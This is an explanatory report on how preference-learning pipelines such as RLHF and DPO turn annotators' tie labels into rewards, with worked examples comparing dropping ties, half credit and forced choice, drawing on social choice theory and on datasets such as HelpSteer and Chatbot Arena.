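# How preference learning combines annotators who report ties into one reward

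## From annotators' comparisons to a single reward

Preference learning methods train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models that merely continue a text into assistants that answer questions. Developers recruit annotators to make these judgments. Annotators disagree with one another, and often an annotator sees no difference between two responses or does not care which is better. The label *tie* covers both cases. Training still ends with one number for each response, its reward, so every tie must either affect that number or be discarded. This choice affects how much a few people with a clear preference count relative to many people without one.

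### The pipeline

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from people and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

In the second step, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected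 response.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a score. The reward model can score responses that no annotator has read. The third step uses those scores to train the *policy*, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because reward models have flaws that a heavily optimised policy tends to exploit.

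If the optimisation succeeds completely, the trained policy $\pi^*$ has a simple relation to the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The *reward gap* is the reward of A minus the reward of B. By this formula, a gap of $d$ multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of only 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining people's labels can look minor in the reward but become large in the policy.

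### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from labels to rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B a logistic function of the reward gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

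A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so only the gaps between rewards are meaningful.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises a loss, summed over all comparisons, which for each one is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

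The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the order reverses.

For a single pair the best gap has an exact form, worked here. Suppose $n_A$ annotators choose A, $n_B$ choose B, and the gap $d$ can take any value. The total loss is

$$L(d) = n_A \log(1 + e^{-d}) + n_B \log(1 + e^{d})$$

Its derivative is zero when $\sigma(d) = n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, which means

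$$d = \log \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

So the fitted gap is the logarithm of the win ratio. If 75 annotators choose A and 25 choose B, the gap is $\log 3$, about 1.10. It is also 1.10 if three annotators choose A and one chooses B, since the number of votes cancels. If nobody chooses B there is no best gap at all: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and something else has to stop it, such as a limit on training. (A real reward model scores all pairs with the same parameters, so it will usually miss the ideal gap for any one of them. But this is the value towards which that pair's labels pull.)

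This setup leaves no room for a tie, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to one, and each record needs one chosen and one rejected response. Even when annotators grade how much better a response is, Lambert writes, the most common practice is to keep only which response they preferred. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

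Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labels themselves. As Liu and colleagues lay out the derivation, it begins with the formula for $\pi^*$ above and solves it for the reward. The result is $\beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

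$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

The quantity inside the outer brackets is a reward gap, written in terms of the policy's probabilities. DPO therefore has the same problem with ties, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### Why one reward for many people is a vote

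A 75–25 split can be read in two ways. The usual statistical reading is that each response has a true quality, every annotator perceives it with some error, and the split is evidence that A is moderately better. Liu and colleagues point out that this reading assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. The second reading is that 75 people prefer A, 25 prefer B, none of them has made an error, and they would all give the same answers if asked again.

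The loss gives $\log 3$ in both cases. But on the second reading, $\log 3$ may not match any person's view of the two responses. It is a compromise between people who disagree, and the loss function determines what that compromise is. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe reward modelling under real disagreement as preference aggregation, the subject of social choice theory, which studies how voting rules and similar procedures turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

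A different rule for combining annotators' preferences could have produced a different reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the loss functions used in preference learning implement different voting rules, so replacing one with another changes how annotators' preferences are combined.

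*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats annotators as voters and prompt–response pairs as candidates, then lists where the comparison with elections fails. An election has a fixed set of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. An annotator sees only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and different annotators see different ones. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to assign scores, including to responses that did not exist when the annotators made their comparisons. A theorem about voting rules is therefore best read as describing one prompt with plentiful labels, before the reward model generalises from them.

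### Indifference and incomparability

Voting theory starts from how one person ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the basic terms from a single relation, "at least as good as". A person has a *strict preference* for A over B if they consider A at least as good as B, but not B at least as good as A. *Indifference* means they consider each at least as good as the other and so value them equally, as most people value two crisp banknotes of the same denomination. *Incomparability* means they consider neither at least as good as the other, so they neither rank one higher nor hold them equal.

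A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of options. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A *strict order* is a complete and transitive ranking without ties, such as A above B above C. A *weak order* is also complete and transitive but allows ties, such as A above B and C, which are tied. A weak order can therefore express indifference but not incomparability. The same is true of a reward model because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other.

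People who report ties often can't satisfy transitivity. The encyclopedia entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a taster might call every neighbouring pair a tie. But the same taster can easily tell the first cup from the last and prefers one of them, so no weak order fits all of the taster's answers.

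Incomparability is harder to detect, because an annotator who finds two responses incomparable may well press the same button as one who finds them equal. Philosophers test for it with the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with an example from Joseph Raz. Someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist judges neither to be better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two were not equal. Similarly, an annotator might report a tie between a warm but vague reply to a grieving user and an exact but cold one. If the annotator prefers the warm reply once a clumsy phrase in it is corrected, the earlier tie looks like indifference, but if the annotator still reports a tie, it looks like incomparability.

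Some critics of the argument hold that the options do have a ranking and the person lacks the knowledge to see it. John Broome and others think the word "better" is vague in such cases. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". She reserves "incomparable" for cases where none of the four relations holds. The encyclopedia follows her usage and calls the broader category "incommensurable". As with the coffee cups, an improvement too small to notice will not break any tie, so the test works only with a change that the annotator would clearly prefer.

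### The voting terms

One set of ballots from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates most of the remaining vocabulary. Twenty-one voters rank four options from best to worst:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

The *margin* of one option over another is the number of people who strictly prefer the first minus the number who strictly prefer the second. Eleven voters rank C above B and ten rank B above C, so C has a margin of 1 over B. C also beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 14 to 7. C is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons.

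The *Borda count* instead ranks options by their total wins over all other options across voters. B has 13 wins against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, for a total of 44. C has 38, so B wins the Borda count even though a majority prefers C to B. Both methods have had serious defenders since the eighteenth century, and people still disagree about which is better.

*Weak Pareto* requires a rule to rank B above D when every voter does, as all 21 do here. *Strong Pareto* also requires this ranking when some voters prefer B and all the rest are indifferent. If one voter preferred B and the other twenty were indifferent, only strong Pareto would require the rule to rank B above D. The two conditions are identical when nobody is indifferent, so the distinction doesn't matter in a theory that covers only strict rankings.

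Much of the theory covers only strict rankings. The 21 voters had to rank the options without ties. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that connects voting theory with DPO, gives every voter a strict order. Dai and Fleisig write preferences only as "a is preferred to a′". Halpern and colleagues deal with annotators' ties in a footnote, which adds half the share of ties to the share of wins. A prominent exception is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which shows that with three or more options, no method of building a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow let people submit weak orders, which allow ties, and read the ties as indifference. This raises the number of possible ballots on three options from 6 to 13.

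### One hundred annotators, ninety ties

If 100 annotators compare responses A and B and each strictly prefers one, the margin determines the win ratio and vice versa. This is no longer true when annotators can report ties. Suppose nine prefer A, one prefers B, and 90 report a tie.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and nine prefer A, one prefers B and 90 report a tie. It seems fairly clear that A should get the higher reward, since more people prefer it, but it is less clear how much higher. The win ratio is the same as in a 90–10 vote, while the margin of 8 is the same as in a 54–46 vote. A large reward gap would push the policy hard towards A based on ten people's preferences, when 90 others reported none. A small gap would leave the policy nearly unchanged, although the nine may be the only annotators for whom the choice matters (perhaps B misnames their community, and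 nobody else noticed). The Bradley–Terry model cannot determine the right gap, because it assigns no probability to a tie, which is the label 90 of the 100 annotators gave.

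## What a tie label can mean

The 90 annotators who reported a tie between A and B may have had different reasons. Some may value the responses equally, because both give the same correct answer in slightly different words. Others may have missed a small but real difference, and others may have found the responses incomparable.

Some annotators may judge only whether each response is good enough. They might report a tie when both are acceptable, even if they would prefer one when pressed, and also when both are bad. An annotator might have no opinion, or might not know enough to form one, as when two responses give conflicting doses for a medicine. Some annotators put in little effort and press whichever button gets them to the next task.

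These seven reasons support different conclusions about the reward gap. Two equally good responses should have a gap of zero, but a tie from an annotator who read neither response is no evidence about the gap. Whether a pipeline can treat these ties differently depends first on the options annotators see.

### What the interface records

In an early and influential design, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors who didn't pick a clip could click "tie" if both looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. "Can't tell" answers were left out of the database. Each clip in a tie was given a training target of 0.5, so the loss on that pair is smallest when the two clips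 have equal predicted reward.

The paper calls the excluded pairs "incomparable", but the instructions to contractors suggest that most were just hard to see. In a pendulum-balancing task, contractors were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Incomparability in the philosophers' sense was probably rare, because each task had a clear goal and the instructions sometimes included a tiebreaker. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and if the two robots were roughly tied on that, the higher one won.

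Later interfaces often removed the tie. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Some developers also require AI judges to choose. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the judge to pick a single winner "no matter how close it is".

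A dataset can contain ties even when annotators are forced to choose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Its scale runs from 3 ("much better") to 1 ("slightly better") in each direction, with no zero. Three to five annotators judge each pair. The pipeline keeps the three scores that agree most, discards the pair if even these differ by more than two points, and rounds their average to a whole number. Some averages round to zero, which the dataset records as A = B.

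If "differ" means the distance between the highest and lowest score, a zero can occur only when two annotators find one response slightly better and the third finds the other slightly better. Their scores of 1, 1 and −1 average to 0.33, which rounds to 0. Any wider split gets discarded, and three scores on the same side average at least 1. Every recorded tie is therefore a two-to-one majority. NVIDIA releases these pairs but does not train its reward models on them, which seems right, since three votes are far too few to establish equality. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that detecting a 56–44 preference between two models takes about 730 decisive judgments, and warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as evidence that the models are equal.

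The HelpSteer3 interface also has a button for "Neither response is valid". If even one annotator presses it, the pipeline deletes the pair, even if the other four preferred one of the responses. Other projects keep this answer as a label. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives annotators "Tie" and "Both Fail" as separate options. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a tie as two equally good responses and adds a fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge". An annotator who knows that both answers are wrong therefore gives the same label as one who has no idea.

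Separating "both good" from "both bad" ties helps only if the pipeline uses the distinction. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the reward gap, so counting a tie as half a win for each response has the same effect whether both responses are excellent or both are dangerous. To lower the scores of two dangerous responses, developers need another signal, such as comparisons with a better response or a separate rating of each one.

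The meaning of a graded scale's midpoint depends on the labels at the ends. Lambert's five-point example runs from "A much better" to "B much better", so its midpoint describes the size of the difference. *HAL* (2026), which trained chatbots to seem more human, measured confidence by asking people to choose among "Certainly A", "Likely A", "Tie", "Likely B" and "Certainly B". Someone who suspects a large difference but cannot tell which response is better could reasonably choose "Tie" on that scale.

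How often people report ties also depends heavily on the question. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and then compare them on five criteria, each with a tie button. Participants reported ties 10% of the time for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations, most of which were requests for information, may have given most participants no safety-related behavior to judge. Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If it is right, counting these ties as judgments of equal safety could make an unsafe model look as safe as a safe one.

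Older participants reported more ties. People aged 18 to 34 reported a tie for the overall winner 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people over 55. For core task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%. Dropping ties would therefore remove a somewhat larger share of older participants' labels.

### Draws in arena-style evaluation

In arena-style evaluation, users ask two anonymous models a question, then pick the better response or declare a draw. The platform turns these results into a rating for each model, often with a system designed for chess, such as Elo. Elo changes a model's rating in proportion to its actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) minus its expected score. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A draw therefore lowers its rating slightly more than a win would have raised it (0.26 against 0.24 of the maximum change).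 The draw counts as evidence that the two models are closer in strength than their ratings suggest.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three datasets totaling about 160,000 battles, of which 30–40% were draws. Taking the battles in order, they predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They compared the usual method with one that left ratings unchanged after a draw but still had to predict draws. Ignoring draw updates improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 0.5% to 1.1% for the other three systems. These gains are small, with Elo's accuracy on one dataset rising from 43.9% to 45.0%. But omitting the same number of battles at random changed almost nothing, so the benefit came from ignoring draws.

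The question predicted draws better than the gap between the two models' ratings did. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Draws were less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps, and by just 4–11%.

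Lee found a stronger link in other data from Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the more one-sided the votes were, the fewer ties users reported (a correlation of −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The results may differ because many of Lee's pairs were very lopsided, with the stronger model typically winning about 82% of decisive votes. Lee also measured closeness from the votes between the two models, whereas Tang and colleagues used overall ratings. Ties probably carry some information about how close two models are, but less than the rating systems assume.

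Both studies compare models, but a reward model compares individual responses. If two models correctly answer an easy arithmetic question, the draw is weak evidence about which model is better but good evidence that the two responses are equally good. So the ties that Tang and colleagues found on easy, objective questions may well correctly label the responses as equal. Their result is therefore a much weaker reason to drop ties when training a reward model than to ignore draws when ranking models.

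### Several acceptable responses

On questions about values, people may accept several responses that differ in substance. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia, where even the year of independence can have two defensible answers, 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Twenty participants judged responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, with a short written reason. They could accept all three or none.

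For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three people. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the other acceptable responses. One of the three response positions came first on only 14 prompts but was acceptable to a majority on 73.

The 79% figure needs care, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they saw, or 65%. Suppose that each person had accepted each response at random with probability $p = 0.65$. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response would be

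$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.72$$

and the chance that at least two of three responses reach that majority would be

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.80$$

This report's calculation gives almost exactly the observed share. That share therefore reflects how readily people accepted responses, and is not by itself evidence that they agreed on particular ones. Chua and colleagues do have other evidence against careless acceptance. Participants' written reasons were often coherent, and those who accepted more responses did not pick unpopular ones more often.

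In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a single participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. A forced choice between two accepted responses would have recorded one as the loser, without showing that it was acceptable. But a person can accept two responses and still prefer one. Participants judged each response separately, so the data do not show how many would have reported a tie in a direct comparison.

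Participants in this study could also skip any prompt that made them uncomfortable, and Chua and colleagues removed any prompt that not all three people had answered. One person's skip could therefore remove two other people's answers, much as one "Neither response is valid" does in HelpSteer3.

### Answers without a stable opinion

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotation data also contain non-attitudes, along with *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient, and measurement errors such as misreading the task.

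To test this, they looked for people who had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 of these pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same response, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

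These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, and the classification depends partly on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. The scores also aren't ties, but they suggest that forced choice produces apparent preferences from people who have no opinion. A tie button lets these people avoid choosing, but giving each response half credit then treats them as having judged the responses equal.

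Ghafouri and colleagues argue against low effort, a simpler explanation for inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

Treating unreliable answers as missing can change whose standards the labels reflect. In PluriHarms, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared view, filtering should not push ratings in one direction. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything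 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter partly selects for strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### What annotators are there to do

How much a tie should count also depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under the *extension* model, annotators answer as the system's designers would. Under the *evidence* model, they help establish something the designers don't know, such as a fact or a community's opinion. Under the *authority* model, they are a representative group with some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne applies these models to how developers select, instruct and check annotators and combine their answers. This report works out what the models imply for ties.

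OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In such a project, an annotator who reports a tie is predicting that the designers would see no difference. If the designers do see one, they can overrule the tie. An annotator who cannot tell what the designers want should leave the vote blank and ask them.

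When annotators provide evidence about a fact, the weight a tie deserves depends on what the annotator knows. If a pharmacist checks two answers about a dose and finds them equally accurate, that tie is strong evidence that the gap is near zero, whereas a tie from someone who can't judge doses is no evidence at all. If only the nine annotators who prefer A noticed that B misnames their community, the 90 ties should carry almost no weight. But if the 90 knew the correct name and looked for errors, their ties are good evidence that the gap is small.

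But ties should be kept when the goal is to find out what a community thinks, because the indifference of 90 people is then part of the finding. Dropping the ties would make a largely indifferent community appear to favour A by nine to one. Even "no opinion" should be reported, as "don't know" is in an opinion poll.

Under the authority model, an annotator who reports a tie may want the system to treat both responses equally, or may want to abstain and let others decide. If the 90 want equal treatment, a large reward gap overrides them. If they are abstaining, the nine should prevail over the one. A tie button can't distinguish these wishes, so developers would have to ask annotators which they meant. Developers would also need a strong reason to exclude people for being inconsistent, since voters don't normally lose their vote for changing their minds.

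Many instructions do not make the annotator's role clear. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean judging them by company policy, their own standards or their community's standards. Ties collected under such instructions may include judgments of all three kinds.

### Equal votes and missing votes

For judgments about which response is better, the seven reasons for a tie call for different treatment:

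| Reason for the tie | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Equal value | As an equal vote |
| Difference too small to notice | As an equal vote, understood as a small gap |
| Both acceptable | As an equal vote only if the annotator has no further preference |
| Both bad | As an equal vote if they are equally bad, with a separate record that both fail |
| Incomparability | As a missing vote |
| No opinion or unable to judge | As a missing vote, unless the aim is to measure opinion |
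| Low effort | As a missing vote |

Under the authority model, an annotator's explicit wish to abstain or to have the responses treated equally would override the table.

A tie can mean that the annotator noticed no difference between the two options. This is some evidence that the gap between them is small, because people would probably have noticed a large one, but it doesn't show that the gap is zero. Some tie-aware models therefore include a threshold below which annotators see no difference.

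Incomparability is the most debatable row, since the annotator has read and understood both responses. In the small-improvement test, such an annotator reports that B ties with both A and an improved version, A+. Counting the two ties as equal votes would pull the rewards of A and A+ towards B's, and so towards each other, even though the annotator thinks A+ is better than A. Treating them as missing votes avoids this, but gives a careful annotator no influence on either comparison.

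Low effort needs evidence other than the tie itself, such as a failed attention check or an impossibly fast answer. Otherwise developers would end up removing people because they are often indifferent. (An annotator may also report a tie strategically, which no button can reveal.)

The two buttons used in 2017 already separate most equal votes from most missing ones. They do not identify incomparability or distinguish "both good" from "both bad", but developers could ask a sample of the annotators who report ties whether a small improvement to one response would break the tie, and whether either response is good enough to use. With a single tie button and no follow-up, any rule for counting the 90 ties rests on a guess about why annotators pressed it.

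## Dropping ties, forcing a choice or splitting the vote

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser in every record, so the 90 ties between A and B must be converted or removed before training. Developers can drop the ties, give each response half credit, or omit the tie button so that those 90 people have to pick. For the same hundred people, the resulting reward gaps differ more than tenfold in size, and a forced choice can put B ahead.

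### Three conversions of the same hundred labels

Dropping ties leaves nine votes for A and one for B. The best gap is the logarithm of the win ratio:

$$d = \log\frac{9}{1} \approx 2.20$$

Half credit splits the 90 ties into 45 votes for each response:

$$d = \log\frac{9+45}{1+45} = \log\frac{54}{46} \approx 0.16$$

The result of a forced choice depends on how the 90 pick. If they choose at random, the expected totals are again 54 and 46. The loss is a sum over votes, so its average over all the ways the 90 could choose is exactly the half-credit loss. In a single round of voting, though, the number of random votes for A has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so B finishes ahead about 17% of the time. Over thousands of similar comparisons these errors mostly cancel, but they may not cancel on a topic that comes up only a few times.

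People who don't care which response wins may still pick one more often than the other. If 60% of the 90 indifferent annotators pick B, A ends with 45 votes and B with 55, and the reward gap is $\log(45/55)$, about −0.20.

| Conversion | Votes for A | Votes for B | Reward gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping ties | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion |
| Half credit | 54 | 46 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
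| Forced choice, random picks | 54 (expected) | 46 (expected) | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Forced choice, 60% of picks for B | 45 | 55 | −0.20 | 0.13 |

The last column applies the formula for a fully optimised policy with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops long before the odds change by a factor of billions, but the column shows how far apart the targets are.

To see the general pattern, let $a$, $b$ and $t$ be the shares of annotators who prefer A, prefer B and report a tie, and let $m = a - b$ be the margin as a share of all annotators. Dropping ties gives a gap of $\log(a/b)$. Under half credit, A's share of the vote is $a + t/2$, which equals $(1+m)/2$, so the gap is

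$$d = \log\frac{1+m}{1-m} \approx 2m \quad \text{for small } m$$

Dropping ties therefore keeps the win ratio but loses the margin, while half credit does the reverse. With nine wins, one loss and 990 ties among 1,000 annotators, dropping ties would still give 2.20, but half credit would give 0.016.

### How large a bias reverses the result

Suppose each indifferent annotator picks B with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the bias. A's expected share of the vote minus B's is

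$$\left[a + t\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta\right)\right] - \left[b + t\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta\right)\right] = m - 2\delta t$$

The sign flips when $2\delta t > m$, where $t$ is the tie share, $\delta$ is the bias and $m$ is the margin share. With 90% ties and a margin share of 8%, a bias of 4.4 percentage points cancels A's lead. If 49 of the 90 pick B, the vote is level, and if 50 do, B wins.

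Biases of this size are plausible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset whose annotators also had no tie option. They rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, so 56% of the slight preferences went to the second. If the 90 split the same way and B always appeared second, B would win by 51 to 49. Part of the preference for the second response may reflect real differences in quality, since stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and separate helpfulness ratings also favor them.

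Developers can cancel a position bias by showing each response first half the time. This doesn't help with a bias towards something in the response itself, such as length or a confident tone. If indifferent annotators tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to reward length, even though none of them preferred the longer response.

Some annotators who report a tie do have a preference, which is the argument for forcing a choice. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Their annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same rating. In the running example, suppose 20 of the 90 look again, notice that B misnames the community and choose A, while the other 70 split evenly. A then wins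 by 64 to 36, and the gap rises to 0.58.

Slight preferences can be unstable, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found "slightly better" labels so inconsistent that they used only "much better" ones to test models.

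### Abstainers or voters for equality

Suppose 90 of 100 annotators report a tie and the other ten split nine to one. Dropping the ties treats the 90 as abstaining, so the other ten determine the result. This is suitable if the 90 made no judgment. If they judged the two responses equally good, half credit is more suitable because it counts each tie as a vote for a reward gap of zero.

The 90 are probably a mixture. If $e$ of them are voting for equality and the rest are abstaining, the gap is

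$$d = \log\frac{9 + e/2}{1 + e/2}$$

If 10 of the 90 ties are votes for equality, the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. It falls to 0.41 if 30 are, and to 0.16 if all 90 are. Dropping ties can therefore badly overstate the gap even when most of the 90 annotators are abstaining. A developer could estimate $e$ by following up with a small sample of annotators, instead of treating all or none of the ties as votes for equality.

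The two treatments differ most when nobody prefers B. Suppose the one annotator who preferred B had reported a tie instead, leaving nine votes for A and 91 ties. Dropping the ties makes the vote unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the best gap rises from 2.20 to infinity. With half credit, it rises only from 0.16 to $\log(54.5/45.5)$, about 0.18. Dropping ties would give an infinite gap even with one vote for A and 99 ties.

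DPO has this problem too, despite its penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula for the policy that DPO would ideally reach. If annotators prefer A with probability $\gamma$, this policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

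As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit for any $\beta$. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair left after dropping ties is unanimous. In practice, early stopping and conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the gaps finite. Giving ties half credit would also limit the gaps.

### What developers do with ties

Published pipelines mostly drop ties, often along with weak preferences. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked annotators whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model and DPO policies on pairs rated at the top two levels and discarded "samples with similar responses".

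In the running example, this would probably work much like dropping ties. The 90 would have to pick a response but could mark it as only marginally better, and Meta would then discard their picks, along with any bias in them. The nine's votes would count only if they marked A as more than slightly better.

The amount of discarded data can grow as models improve. In Meta's previous project, annotators could use a single label for a response that was "negligibly better" or for cases where they were unsure. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of these labels rose dramatically over 14 weekly batches because annotators were increasingly comparing two good responses. Chen and colleagues call it wasteful to pay for judgments and then discard many of them, although they found that adding closely matched pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse.

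HelpSteer2-Preference combines a forced choice with dropping ties. Using the same averaging as in HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues got zero for 22% of pairs and excluded them as too uncertain. Agreement between annotators then rose from 0.84 to 0.88 on a statistical measure where 1 is perfect. But removing pairs that annotators disagree on will raise agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

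Dropping a whole pair is different from dropping only its tied labels. If a pipeline averaged all 100 labels in the running example, counting ties as zero, the result would round to zero even if all nine called A "much better", the top score of 3. The pipeline would then discard the pair, and the nine would have no influence. Dropping only the tied labels would let them determine the reward.

Dropping tied pairs can also change the mix of languages in the data. In the newer HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues found that scores for English, science and coding prompts clustered around a clear preference for one response, while scores for other languages clustered around zero. Discarding the zeros probably removes a larger share of the non-English data. The scores may differ because a separate company supplied the annotators for the other languages, or because those prompts were easier.

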